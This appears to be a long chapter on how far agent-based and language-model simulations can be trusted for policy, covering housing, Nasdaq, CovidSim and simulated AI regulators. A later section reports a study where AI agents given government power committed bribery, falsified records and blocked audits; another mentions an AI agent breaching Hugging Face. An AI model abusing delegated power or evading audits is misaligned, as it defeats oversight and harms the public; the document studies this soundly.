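The models of fines and AI races had only one or two types of firm, with few choices. An agent-based model can contain thousands of actors in different circumstances. Researchers have used such models to test policies for mortgage lending, stock exchanges and epidemics, and some of the results can be checked against later events.

### A housing market with 10,000 households

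The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, can limit how much people borrow to buy homes. To study such limits, Baptista, Farmer and colleagues (2016), in *Macroprudential policy in an agent-based model of the UK housing market*, built a model with 10,000 households, each standing for 2,700 real ones. Some households rent and some own their home. About 4% are buy-to-let investors, who buy homes to rent them out. A single bank represents all mortgage lenders, and a simulated central bank sets the lending rules. Each step of the model is one month:

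1. New households form and others die. Each dead household's wealth goes to another household chosen at random.
2. Households receive their income, pay tax and spend money.
3. Those that need a home decide whether to rent or buy. Owners decide whether to sell, which they do about once every 11 years.
4. Buyers bid for the best home they can afford. If several want the same one, its price rises slightly, and it goes to a random bidder who can still pay.
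5. The bank raises its interest rate if it has lent more than its target, and lowers it if it has lent less.

The choice between renting and buying shows what a decision rule looks like. A household compares R, the yearly cost of renting, with B, its yearly mortgage payments minus the amount by which it expects the home to gain value. In simplified form, the chance that it decides to buy is

1 / (1 + e^(−(R − B)/3,500)).

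Households in the model expect prices to rise half as fast as they did over the past year. Suppose renting costs £12,000 a year and the mortgage payments on a £200,000 home come to £13,000. If prices did not change last year, B, the mortgage payments minus the expected gain, is £13,000 and the chance of buying is 43%. If prices rose by 5%, the household expects a gain of 2.5%, or £5,000, so B falls to £8,000 and the chance of buying rises to 76%. The extra buyers push prices up further, which raises expectations again, so the model produces booms that nobody programmed into it.

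To calibrate the model, Baptista and colleagues first set incomes, death rates and sellers' price cuts directly from surveys, official statistics and property listings. They then adjusted the values for which they had no suitable data until the model's averages roughly matched nine housing indicators that the Bank monitors. For example, they tuned the rule for renting or buying to produce the right shares of renters and owners.

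They then limited mortgages to 3.5 times a household's income, with an exemption for 15% of mortgages. Without regulation, the simulated bank lends up to six times income. For a household earning £40,000 a year, the limit therefore fell from £240,000 to £140,000. The standard deviation of house-price growth fell from 1.21 to 1.09, so booms and busts became somewhat milder. Lending to buy-to-let investors, whom the limit did not cover, rose by 7.7%. Carro, Hinterschweiger and colleagues (2022), in *Heterogeneous effects and spillovers of macroprudential policy in an agent-based model*, found similar spillovers into the rental market with a later version.

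British data can't confirm or refute these figures. The Bank's real limit took effect in October 2014, two years before the paper, and restricts loans of 4.5 times income or more. Baptista and colleagues chose 3.5 only as an illustration, and their model describes a long-run average, not any particular year. Lending figures alone would not show whether the limit increased buy-to-let lending, because the government also raised taxes on landlords from 2016.

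The case for the model therefore rests on its resemblance to real markets. It produces plausible price cycles, and each extra percentage point of credit growth goes with 0.13 points of house-price growth, compared with 0.2 in an American study. That justifies investigating the spillover to landlords, but not presenting 7.7% to a minister as a forecast.

### Penny prices on Nasdaq

Nasdaq, an American stock exchange, offers a better test because researchers made their predictions before the rule changed. In the late 1990s, it priced shares in steps of a sixteenth of a dollar. According to CIO Insight's *Case Study*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission was planning to require steps of one cent. A company called BiosGroup built a model to predict the effects. Outkin, one of the model's creators, describes it in *An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market* (2012).

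In the model, dealers and investors trade a single share whose underlying value changes at random. Investors receive imprecise information about this value, and dealers quote prices at which they will buy and sell. Some dealers learn from experience, so the model can produce strategies that nobody has tried on the real exchange. Nasdaq gave the team records of which dealer made each trade, and the team used them to reconstruct individual dealers' strategies with a precision of up to 60–70%.

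Smaller price steps make it cheaper to jump the queue. Suppose a dealer offers to buy 1,000 shares at $20. With steps of a sixteenth, a rival who wants to buy first must offer $20.0625 a share, or $62.50 more in total. With penny steps, the rival must offer only $10 more. Outkin calls queue-jumping parasitic because traders who do it take advantage of other traders' quotes and contribute little trading of their own.

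Nasdaq began switching to penny prices on 12 March 2001. The table compares the team's six main predictions with the evidence that Outkin reports.

| Prediction | Evidence afterwards |
|---|---|
| Prices will reflect the share's underlying value less well | Strong but indirect support |
| Trading volume will rise, by perhaps 15% to 600% | None reported |
| The effect on investors' wealth may be ambiguous | Strong signs that some types of investor did not benefit |
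| Dealers will change their strategies abruptly | Clear support |
| Gaps between buying and selling prices may cluster around certain values | Nasdaq found significant clustering of quotes |
| Parasitic strategies may become more effective | Nasdaq found more traders stepping ahead of customers' orders |

Darley and Outkin make the comparison in more detail in *Validation* (2007). In *Nasdaq Modeling and Complex Systems Prediction* (2019), Outkin counts five of the six predictions as correct. The exception is presumably the one about volume.

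This score is less impressive than it sounds because one of the model's creators assigned it and several predictions could hardly fail. Almost any substantial increase in trading would fall between 15% and 600%, and an "ambiguous" effect on wealth is compatible with most outcomes. Dealers had also changed their strategies abruptly in 1997, when Nasdaq reduced the step from an eighth to a sixteenth, so someone without a model might have expected them to do so again. The first prediction is hard to check because only a simulation's programmers know a share's true value.

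The prediction about parasitic strategies deserves more credit because it described a specific behaviour and why the new rule would encourage it. High-frequency trading, which critics often say involves such tactics, later became very common. Outkin attributes this partly to penny prices, though faster computers surely mattered too. A regulator who had read the prediction in 2000 would have known what to watch for, but not how large the problem would become.

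Outkin also lists ways traders can defeat such a model. They can discover strategies that nobody foresaw, leave for another market, set up their own trading venue or lobby to change the rules. A model that contains only one exchange leaves out most of these options.

### CovidSim and the decision of March 2020

CovidSim, an epidemic model from Imperial College London, was much more directly connected to a major policy decision. Its simulated people live in households, go to school or work, and infect one another by chance. For *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (2020), Rice, Wynne and colleagues ran it with about 70 million simulated people.

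On 16 March 2020 the Imperial team published Report 9, which compared mitigation, which would slow the epidemic without stopping it, with suppression, which would push the reproduction number (the average number of people each infected person infects) below 1. The team concluded that mitigation would send many times more patients to hospital than the health service could treat, and that suppression was "the only viable strategy". The UK went into lockdown a week later.

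The model's influence is easy to exaggerate. *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2023), which the team's leader wrote for the public inquiry into the pandemic, says that the government had essentially changed course the day before Report 9 was published. Ministers had by then seen slides of the team's results. But health service officials had also told the government's scientific advisers on 13 March that hospitals could not cope under any of the mitigation scenarios, and early intensive care data showed that the epidemic was further advanced than expected. A simpler model from another London university gave very similar results. Report 9 also did not model the lockdown itself. Its strictest package closed schools and universities, cut workplace contacts by 25% and other contacts outside the home by 75%.

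Ferguson acknowledges several errors. The team assumed a reproduction number between 2 and 2.6, but later estimates were around 2.8 to 3. It assumed that 4.4% of infected people would need hospital treatment, when the true figure was about 3%. It also treated young children as no less susceptible than adults. The model contained no care homes, and people in it did not become more cautious as deaths rose.

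None of these errors overturns the main conclusion. Projected deaths are proportional to the share of infected people who die, which later studies put at about 1%. Ferguson calculates that mitigation would have overwhelmed hospitals even if that share had been 0.3%. The mitigation scenario also assumed, optimistically, that people over 70 would cut their contacts by three-quarters. Bankes recommended this kind of argument, in which a strategy fails even under assumptions that favour it.

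The exact numbers were much less reliable. In 2021 computer scientists in the Netherlands, Britain and Poland identified 940 inputs to CovidSim and tested 60 of them. They then varied the 19 that mattered most, running the model 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios. For one scenario, the average death toll was nearly twice the 8,700 that Report 9 had projected, and a few unlikely outcomes were five or six times as high as that projection. The inputs varied by about 20% around their averages, but the projected deaths varied by 61%. Even this wide range did not cover the actual death toll well, because the epidemic had started earlier than either scenario assumed, and varying the inputs could do little to correct for that.

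Rice and colleagues found that CovidSim could track British deaths well with a reproduction number of 3 to 3.5 and an earlier start to the epidemic. This shows that the model could describe what happened, but they chose these values after seeing the data.

In Report 9, adding school and university closures to a package that isolated cases, quarantined households and protected people over 70 increased total simulated deaths. The closures postponed infections until after the other measures had ended, when older people no longer had protection. This result followed from the assumptions that most measures would last three months and that no vaccine would arrive. In reality, restrictions lasted longer, and vaccination began in December 2020. A policymaker who took the result as a general finding about schools would have overlooked the assumptions behind it.

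### Scoring a forecast that changes behaviour

Report 9 also included a scenario in which nobody responded and hundreds of thousands of people died. Because the government and the public did respond, the lower actual death toll does not show that this scenario was wrong. Ferguson separates forecasts from "what if" scenarios, much as Bankes separated predictive models from exploratory ones. The government's page for another Imperial paper, by Ferguson's research centre MRC GIDA (2020), warns readers not to treat its worst case as a forecast.

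The distinction is sound, but it can protect a bad model from criticism. Its defenders can credit the policy if deaths are low and blame the scenario if they are high. A fairer test would be to rerun the model with the measures people actually took. But modellers must then know how much those measures reduced infections, and they often estimate this from the same deaths they want to predict.

Evidence from other countries helps a little. Ferguson points to Bulgaria, which had lifted most restrictions by autumn 2020 and lost about 0.25% of its population in November and December. This makes very high death rates in an uncontrolled epidemic believable, but Bulgaria's population and hospitals differ from Britain's.

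The argument resumed in 2025, when the public inquiry published its conclusions about political decisions. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports the inquiry's finding that, according to modelling, a lockdown on or just after 16 March would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England during the first wave. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, gives the reduction as 48% and reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the inquiry of presenting speculation as fact. An opinion piece in UnHerd calls the figure "simply not credible", citing a review in which lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by only about 3% on average and a study that found no benefit from locking down earlier.

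The disagreement depends on how much voluntary caution had already slowed the spread of infection before the lockdown. The following estimates assume that first-wave deaths are proportional to the number of people infected when the lockdown begins. If infections double every four days, they multiply by 3.4 in a week, so locking down a week earlier prevents about 70% of deaths. If caution has already lengthened the doubling time to eight days, locking down a week earlier prevents about 45%. If caution has stopped the growth altogether, the earlier lockdown prevents none.

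A reduction of nearly half is therefore quite possible, and an average across countries that locked down at different stages can't rule it out. The study of timing is more relevant, but countries that acted early differed from late ones in other ways. Heneghan and Jefferson are right that the 23,000 figure is a model's output, not an observed fact. Its accuracy depends on how fast infections were growing in a week when Britain tested few people and the government had already advised the public to avoid contact.

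### Forecasting contests

Forecasts of ordinary economic conditions are easier to score, because nobody has to imagine a different policy. In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) built a detailed model of a small open economy from national accounts and other official data. They compared its forecasts with those of two standard types of model, a statistical one that predicts several economic series from their own past values and one that derives the economy's behaviour from households and firms that plan ahead. All the forecasts were for periods they had not used for calibration.

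Poledna and colleagues describe their agent-based model as the first that can compete with these benchmarks. This is progress for a method that economists long used mainly to reproduce general patterns, but it also means earlier agent-based models could not match fairly simple statistical benchmarks. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) extends the approach to all 38 OECD members and adds housing markets and more varied households.

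Ferguson reports that epidemic forecasts are usually limited to a few weeks, and that combining several models gives more reliable short-term predictions than using a single model. British advisers typically combined eight to 12 models.

These contests matter less to someone choosing a new rule. A good forecast of next quarter's growth shows that a model describes the economy reasonably well under existing policies, but the Lucas critique still applies when the policy changes. A purely statistical model usually can't represent a new policy at all, which is the main reason to build more complicated models.

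### Three models with the same past

Suppose 100 firms sell hospital agents. Each year, every firm decides whether its agent must ask a clerk before cancelling appointments. The chance that it does so is

a + bx + cF,

where x is the share of firms that did so last year and F is the fine for an incident in millions of dollars. The number b measures how strongly firms copy one another, c measures how strongly they respond to the fine, and a covers all other reasons. Over time, the average share settles at (a + cF)/(1 − b). The fine has been $1 million for many years, 40% of firms ask a clerk, and the regulator is thinking of doubling the fine.

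| Model | a | b (copying) | c (fine) | Share at $1 million | Long-run share at $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 40% | 60% |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 40% | 80% |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 40% | 40% |

All three models reproduce the past average, but the higher fine has no effect in Model C and doubles the share in Model B. A long record might show whether firms copy one another, because if they do, part of a chance rise in one year would carry over into the next. That would distinguish Model A from the other two. Models B and C behave identically under the old fine of $1 million, so no record from that period could distinguish them.

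Trying the higher fine for a year would rule out Model C, but the share would rise to 60% in both A and B. They would diverge only in the second year, when firms in Model B copied the newcomers and the share in that model reached 70%. Rice and colleagues faced the same difficulty with real data. A higher reproduction number made CovidSim fit British deaths, but they acknowledge that changing other parameters could have done so too.

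The copying number b also illustrates a second problem. A behavioural rule nobody has measured can produce the main result. The equivalent in the Bank of England's model is the rule that households expect half of last year's price growth to continue. When Baptista and colleagues changed the rule so that households expected no growth, the cycles of boom and bust almost disappeared. They also found that raising the share of buy-to-let investors from 4% to 16% increased the variability of price growth from 1.2 to 2.3, but made no significant difference without the original rule.

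There is evidence that people extrapolate past prices, so the rule has some basis. But the paper's list of parameters attributes the one-half to a suggestion by the economist John Muellbauer, while other entries cite surveys or sales records. Anyone using the model to decide how tightly to regulate landlords should first check how the results change if the number is 0.3 or 0.7.

### The usual remedies

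Modellers can keep every set of numbers that fits the past and simulate the new policy with each one. In the example, the regulator would report that doubling the fine leads to a share between 40% and 80%. Reporting this range is more honest than giving a single figure. If 50% would justify the policy, the range also shows that the decision depends on whether Model C is right. But it includes only the models that somebody thought of, and as Ferguson points out, such an analysis presents uncertainty without reducing it.

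Another remedy is to ask several teams to build models independently. British epidemic advisers required at least two and usually had three or more. This helps catch programming errors and eccentric assumptions, but it can't correct an omission that all the teams share. None of the models the committee used before the lockdown explicitly represented care homes. Waiting for agreement also takes time. In a statement published by the UK COVID-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson complains that the modelling committee did not report an estimate of the virus's fatality rate until after 1 March 2020, although Imperial had published one on 11 February.

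Better data on individual behaviour help with both problems. Nasdaq's trading records let researchers see what each dealer did, so they did not have to guess strategies from prices alone. An AI regulator could record when each firm introduced a safeguard and which competitors already had it. These records would help to measure how much firms copy each other's safeguards under the current fine.

The regulator should also record its predictions before the rule takes effect, state what result would count against each model, and have someone else score them. Before doubling the fine, for example, it could publish the shares that the three models predict after two years (60%, 70% and 40%). An independent auditor would then count the firms. With only 100 firms, chance alone typically moves the share by about five percentage points, so a count of 42 would be strong evidence for Model C, but a count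 of 65 would leave the choice between A and B open for at least another year.

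## Language models playing companies and regulators

An agent-based model needs a formula for every decision, and some of those formulas are guesses, such as the rule that home buyers expect half of last year's price growth to continue. Language-model agents don't need these formulas, because the model generates each decision from a description of the actor's situation.

To simulate Brackwater, a program could give a language model the draft reporting rule, the facts about the 400 cancelled appointments and the firm's finances, then ask it whether the firm reports. Unlike a formula, the model can read the rule. It might notice that "interrupted" does not cover a hospital that stayed open, even if the programmer never thought of that argument. But nobody can inspect the model's decision rule, and it has no number that a modeller can change to see the effect, as a formula does. It may also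 answer the same prompt differently the next day, and the reasons it writes may not be what produced its choice.

### What to leave to fixed rules

A simulation can use language models for only some of its parts. In *Regulator-Manufacturer AI Agents Modeling* (Han and Guo, 2024), language models played one regulator and ten makers of medical devices, while equations worked out the consequences. Each maker read new regulations and chose a strategy, which changed the numbers in the equations. A formula then determined whether the device won approval by adding its scores for safety, effectiveness and compliance and dividing the total by a score for harmful side effects. A device with scores of 8, 7 and 9 and a side-effect score of 4 gets 24 / 4 = 6, and passes if the threshold is 6 or lower. The scores came from the makers' own submissions, so the formula's reliability depended on the simulated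 firms reporting honestly.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave and colleagues, October 2026) separates more clearly what language models decide from what fixed rules calculate. Language models make the monthly plans of the developers, the regulator and the funders. Fixed rules calculate test scores, market shares, incidents, news coverage and customers' choices. The program also controls what information each actor receives. For example, no prompt contains the developers' true abilities, so no actor can use them by mistake. A second version replaces the language models with simple formulas, and comparing the two shows which results depend on the language models.

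### One month in a simulated AI industry

Each of the six simulated developers has a level of ability in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic tasks. Each month has five steps:

1. Every developer divides its budget among research, safety and product, and decides which tests to prioritise.
2. The evaluator scores all the developers and publishes a leaderboard.
3. Developers compare their scores with what they expected and revise their beliefs about what each test rewards.
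4. The program draws incidents at random, and a news outlet covers the larger ones.
5. Customers may switch developer, the regulator may act, and funders distribute money.

In simplified form, the chance that a developer has an incident in a given month is

0.20 × (1 − 1.5s) × (0.3 + 1.5m) × √M,

where s is the share of its budget that it spends on safety, m its market share and M the size of the whole market, which starts at 1. A developer with a third of the market that spends 20% on safety has an 11% chance of an incident in the first month. If it spends 40%, the chance is 6%. The program then gives each incident one of the four severities at random.

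The regulator sees the leaderboard, market shares, recent incidents and headlines, but not the developers' budgets. It can choose among six measures:

| Measure | Main effect in the model |
|---|---|
| Request a voluntary commitment | Developers talk more about safety |
| Publish an advisory | Cautious and business customers trust the leaderboard 10% less |
| Require safety disclosure | Research becomes 5% less productive |
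| Commission an audit | Research becomes 15% less productive for three months |
| Impose a sanction | Research suffers, and funders give 10% less |
| Open an emergency investigation | Immediate response to a critical incident |

This regulator is much more detailed than the ones in the game-theory models, but two design choices make the simulation a poor test of oversight. First, the program has a fixed rule that a sanction cuts a developer's chance of an incident by a quarter, so the simulation can't show whether sanctions work. Second, the prompts for the developers never mention the regulator's measures. A language model playing a sanctioned company gets only indirect evidence of the sanction, through slower research and reduced funding, so it can't look for a way round the rule. The formula-driven developers do respond to the regulator, moving two percentage points of their budget from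 research to safety for each recent measure against them, up to six points.

Dave and colleagues also tried removing the regulator. The effect on market concentration was small or changed direction between runs, and they drew no conclusion from it. The developers knew so little about the regulator that the result would not be evidence about real regulation anyway.

In 50 runs with language models, one developer's final market share ranged from 7% to 81%, depending largely on when it had its first critical incident. A regulator who relied on a single run, however convincing, could therefore have expected that company to dominate the market or to hold only a small share of it.

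### Why secret test questions sometimes backfired

Dave and colleagues mainly tested whether keeping test questions secret brings scores closer to what customers experience. They compared five arrangements, from fully public to fully secret, with 50 formula-driven runs and ten language-model runs of each. For each of 13 tests, they measured the gap between a developer's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match the test.

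In the language-model runs, going from fully public to fully secret narrowed the gap on ten tests. In all ten runs, it widened the gap on the tests of clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and instruction following.

The reason is that the secret questions in the simulation reward a slightly different mix of abilities from the published ones. If a developer's ability in area i is cᵢ, its score changes by

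Σ cᵢ × (secret weight of i − public weight of i).

The invented numbers below show how this can increase or decrease a gap. The clinical test mainly rewards knowledge, where the developer scores 0.5, but also rewards reasoning, where it scores 0.7. The coding test mainly rewards coding, where the developer scores 0.7, but also rewards communication, where it scores 0.5. In both tests, secrecy moves a tenth of the weight from the main ability to the other one.

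| Test | Public weights | Public score | Secret weights | Secret score | Customer satisfaction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.54 | Grows from 0.02 to 0.04 |
| Coding | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.60 | Shrinks from 0.06 to 0.04 |

In the simulation, developers are better at reasoning than at knowledge because the 13 tests reward reasoning more. A secret clinical test that gives slightly more weight to reasoning therefore raises their scores, although doctors find the product no more useful than before. When Dave and colleagues kept the questions secret but left the weights unchanged, the consistent pattern disappeared, and each test's gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs.

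The language models had little to do with this result. The formula-driven developers cannot tell a secret test from a public one, yet their gaps moved in the same direction on 12 of the 13 tests. In those runs, rescoring the same abilities with different weights accounted for at least 93% of the effect. The developers' choices mattered in one way, because their starting abilities would have given the wrong direction for three tests. But Dave and colleagues wrote the weights by hand, and when they included a test of specialist knowledge in the opening set, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the formula-driven runs.

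The researchers call the simulation "a laboratory, not a crystal ball" and claim only that it shows the direction of effects and the conditions that produce them. They did not check whether any real test has secret questions that reward different abilities from its published ones. Even so, a regulator that keeps some of its test scenarios for hospital agents secret should make sure they test the same abilities, in the same proportions, as the scenarios it publishes.

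### One prompt or many agents?

Giving every stakeholder its own agent seems more realistic than asking one language model what will happen to all of them. Le and colleagues tested whether it is also more accurate, using PolicyCast (September 2026), the collection of dated AI policies they used in their test of which bills pass.

Le and colleagues asked language models which of 34 groups, such as chipmakers, would be affected by each of 153 policies, and whether the policy would help or harm them. One version asked about all the groups in a single prompt, and another used a separate agent for each group. The researchers scored the answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and mistaken answers. When predicting help or harm, the single prompt's F1 was 0.07 to 0.12 higher than the separate agents' with all three language models.

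Letting the agents communicate did not raise their scores to the level of a single prompt. When the agents could read one another's answers and revise their own, scores changed by at most 0.02. In a smaller test on 20 policies, 20 rounds of targeted messages lowered one model's score by 0.09. The single prompt probably does better because it lets the model compare all the groups at once, while an agent playing chipmakers focuses mainly on chipmakers.

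Past cases helped the models more than detailed character profiles did. Showing the models 16 earlier policies with the answers improved scores in eight of nine set-ups. Adding detailed profiles of each group's activities and interests cut one model's score from 0.61 to 0.45. The best result came from a small model that Le and colleagues trained on earlier cases. It scored 0.85 on judging whether policies would help or harm 12 broader groups, at least 0.17 more than much larger models that had only received prompts.

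All the models in these comparisons are old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones might make better agents. A language model extracted the "correct" answers for the 34 groups from published expert analyses, so a high score means agreement with what experts wrote and may not mean that the policy had those effects. Even so, a regulator who wants to predict which groups a rule will hurt should try a single prompt with past examples before paying for a multi-agent simulation. Agents make more sense when the order of actions matters, as when one firm's report leads another to search its own records.

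### When the prompt supplies the answer

Le and colleagues also looked at why simulated organisations change their behaviour. In 121 cases where an agent had accepted another's proposal, they returned the accepting agent to the same starting point and varied what it read.

| What the agent read | Share that then took the action |
|---|---|
| No proposal | 5.8% |
| The other agent's full argument | 35.5% |
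| Only a mention that the action was available | 40.5% |

Naming the option was enough, and there is no sign the argument added anything, since the difference between the last two rows could be chance.

Listing a firm's options in the prompt can seriously distort a test of a reporting rule. Suppose a prompt tells Brackwater that it can report, stay silent or delay while its lawyers consider the wording. If a third of the simulated firms delay, the rule may encourage delay, or the firms may be choosing it because the prompt listed it. The modeller can run the simulation again without mentioning delay. If the firms no longer delay, the first result was due more to the prompt than to the rule.

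Other instructions have even larger effects. In a simulation of American export controls on semiconductors, none of the 77 coalitions that agents proposed included both American and Chinese members. When agents were instructed to include a partner from the opposing bloc, 37 of 72 proposed coalitions included both.

Even an identical prompt can produce different decisions. Dave and colleagues inserted news of a cheap and powerful open model into a simulation. In the first run, four of the five other developers raised the share of their budgets spent on research by three to nine percentage points. In three repeats, the changes ranged from a cut of eight points to a rise of four. The companies' written reasoning echoed the news every time, so anyone reading only the text would have thought the simulation was consistent.

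### Harm reduction that readers perceive

Barnett and colleagues presented a search for combinations of policies at FAccT 2026, a conference on fairness and accountability. They use language models to rewrite and judge stories about a harm, rather than to play firms. Their score therefore measures perceived harm reduction, and nobody has observed whether the policies actually reduce harm.

Their results depend heavily on the weights that a policy analyst chooses. The search usually returned only one or two measures when harm reduction, cost and public support counted equally, but 11 on average when only harm reduction counted. Some of those measures were impossible or illegal. For example, one set of measures against sensationalism in the media included a ban on using AI to misrepresent facts, which the researchers' expert panel had ruled out. When the search ignored cost, it also ignored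 the experts' judgment of what was feasible, and two-thirds of the results contained at least one impossible or illegal measure.

Barnett and colleagues checked the judging model against 109 people who rated 18 stories. Its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.79 for severity and 0.71 for how many people the harm would affect, which are good results for such a subjective task. In an earlier set of stories, each rated by only six or seven people, the raters hardly agreed with one another.

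This check covers the judge, but the writer may be less reliable. In the equal-weight runs, one or two measures lowered perceived severity by 1.28 points on a five-point scale and 11 measures lowered it by 1.76, so most of the apparent benefit came from the first measure or two. One of the most popular choices was a promise by technology companies to be open about their use of data, and it is hard to believe that this would do so much against political manipulation. A language model asked to rewrite a story as if a policy were in force may write one in which the policy works. The story will not include a company that ignores the rule or a regulator that never finds out unless someone asks for one.

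The method is more useful for narrowing a long list of measures, as Barnett and colleagues intend. Their runs cost $60 to $180 each and took a couple of days. Two-thirds of the recommended combinations appeared only once, so an analyst should run the search several times and look for measures that recur.

### Corruption in simulated governments

Some simulations study the language model itself. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) tested whether AI agents would abuse power if a government gave them some. The agents played ministries, courts, central banks and parliaments in three invented systems of government. The "communist" system concentrated executive power, the "socialist" one had an elected parliament and a formal role for unions and cooperatives, and the "federal" one separated powers as in the United States.

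Another language model read the transcripts and flagged abuses such as bribery, false records and blocked audits. The table shows how many runs contained at least one clear abuse, for four of the six models tested.

| Model playing the officials | "Communist" | "Socialist" | "Federal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 88% | 30% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 100% | 70% | 90% |
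| Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government mattered more than the choice of model, except where a model failed every time. The first two rows partly support this, since both models did best in the "socialist" system. But the worst system was different for each of the two, and the failure rate in the "socialist" system ranged from 10% to 100% depending on the model.

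Each percentage comes from only 8 to 12 runs. Four failures in 10 runs are compatible with a true rate from 12% to 74%, so the difference between Claude's 40% and 80% could easily be chance. The three systems also differed in their number of institutions, their economies and their available roles, so it is hard to attribute the results to any one form of oversight. In further runs with GPT-5 mini, removing the political labels did not change the broad pattern, so the word "communist" alone did not cause it.

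Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru report that the Qwen model with 9 billion parameters committed severe corruption in half of its "socialist" runs, while the smaller model with 4 billion parameters did so in all of them. These results cast doubt on their suggestion that sufficiently capable models overwhelm any institutional restraint.

The judging model may also have inflated the rates. On a sample of 200 transcript segments, people agreed with 82% of its flags, and it caught 74% of the segments that people considered corrupt. It therefore missed more corrupt segments than it wrongly flagged, and Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru call the reported rates mildly conservative. That conclusion follows for single segments but not for whole runs, because one false flag makes a whole run count as corrupt. In a run of 150 segments without corruption, a judge that wrongly flags one in 200 would flag at least one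 segment 53% of the time.

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru warn against reading the rates as descriptions of real political systems. As a test of AI agents, though, the study has an advantage over most simulations with language models, because its agents do not stand in for people. If a hospital plans to let Brackwater's agent approve its own exceptions to a safety rule, a regulator can put that same agent in a simulated hospital and watch what it does. The regulator still has to check whether the agent would behave the same way in a real hospital. If a language model also plays Brackwater's lawyer, who is a person, the regulator needs separate evidence that the model decides as a lawyer would.

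### Plausibility and proof

Such evidence is often missing. A review by Larooij and Törnberg, which Le and colleagues cite, found that in 15 of 35 studies with language-model agents, the only check was whether the results seemed plausible.

That is a weak test, because language models write plausible text even when they are wrong. In one simulation by Le and colleagues, agents playing NVIDIA and Microsoft each proposed partnering with the other to supply computing power for a US research programme. The idea was plausible, and both companies did support the programme. But according to the records, they made separate commitments to the government, of $30 million and $20 million.

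Agents also tend to be too alike. Dave and colleagues cite research showing that agents drift towards an average personality, and that most studies that measured variety found less of it than among people. Suppose 10 in 100 real developers would hide a serious incident. If a language model always gave the typical answer, all 100 simulated developers would report theirs. The simulated reporting rate of 100% would look close to the true 90%, but the simulation would include none of the firms that hide incidents, which are the ones the regulator needs to worry about.

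Giving simulated companies different descriptions only partly stops them from behaving alike. In Dave and colleagues' main runs, one language model played all six developers. When secret tests delayed the scores, three companies with different descriptions explained the delay in nearly the same words. The choice of model also affected safety spending. The simulated developers spent about 20% to 24% of their budgets on safety when Claude Opus 4.6 played them, and 26% to 30% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. A regulator could therefore make its simulated industry look more careful just by choosing a different model.

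Leakage makes past events a poor test, because a language model's training data may include how they turned out. Le and colleagues left all evidence from after the cutoff out of their prompts, but the models could still produce later facts when questioned directly. Dave and colleagues gave their simulated developers fictional names, but the descriptions follow the public image of real companies closely enough that a model might link them to those companies. A model trained on the news of summer 2026 could also easily "predict" that an AI agent might break into Hugging Face. Testing whether simulation could have helped California's drafters would require a model whose training ended before the breach.

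### The case for language-model agents

Supporters can point to successes. Barnett and colleagues cite work in which language models sometimes predicted the results of experiments on people better than human forecasters. Dave and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Aher and colleagues that repeated classic experiments with simulated participants and compared the results with published human data. The experiments included Milgram's study of obedience and the ultimatum game, in which one player offers to split a sum of money and the other can reject the offer. Another team compared a simulated social network with real users' activity, both person by person and in total.

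These are the method's best-validated results, but they concern how ordinary people react on average. Famous experiments also appear in many textbooks, so a model may partly remember the results. Aher and colleagues also found an opposite error, "hyper-accuracy", in which simulated people are too accurate. Barnett and colleagues conclude from this literature that language models are better suited to simulating averages, norms and the effects of treatments than the behaviour of particular groups. The few AI companies that would decide whether to admit a serious incident are one such group.

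Dave and colleagues defend the method on different grounds. Nobody outside a company can see its true abilities or how it divides its budget, and no real market lets researchers change one policy while everything else stays the same. Equations become unmanageable when many kinds of actor respond to one another. A simulation can at least suggest what to look for, and their language-model version costs only one or two dollars a run. These are good reasons to use the method to generate ideas, but they are not evidence that the ideas are true.

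An AI regulator can already use language models for tasks whose answers are easy to check. For example, it could ask a model to play a compliance lawyer who wants to avoid filing a report, give it 200 invented incidents, and collect the interpretations of the draft rule that would justify not reporting them. A human lawyer could then reject the bad arguments in an afternoon. This would work as a way to find gaps in the rule's wording even if the simulated lawyer were unlike real ones or interpreted the draft differently in another run. The share of incidents it declined to report would be useless as a forecast until the regulator had compared it with real firms' decisions.

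## Exercises with people and trials with real firms

A language model playing the regulator can suspend Brackwater's agent with one line of text, but a real official must first find out whether the law allows it, who can sign the order and who to call at the company on a Saturday. Regulators can test these steps by rehearsing a rule with the people who would apply it. They can also ask real firms to try complying with a draft rule.

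### A Friday evening at the regulator

In a tabletop exercise, the people responsible for handling a crisis discuss an invented one while a facilitator gives them updates. In a functional exercise, they also do some of the work, such as making calls and drafting orders, but nobody moves patients or shuts down real systems.

Suppose the regulator invites its duty officer, a Brackwater engineer, a hospital manager and a health ministry official to an exercise. The facilitator announces that it is 6 pm on Friday and Brackwater's agent is cancelling appointments at 20 hospitals. The duty officer wants to suspend the agent, but only the director can sign the order, and the director is on a plane. The engineer says the fault is in the underlying model, and the regulator has no power over that model's supplier. The hospital manager has no list of Monday's patients apart from the agent's, and the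 ministry official thought the ministry was in charge.

A computer model would probably reduce all this to one assumption, such as "the regulator acts after two days". The exercise produces a list of problems that people can quickly check against the law and the staff rota. A gap found this way is real even if the scenario is unlikely, as it is when invented incidents are applied to a legal text.

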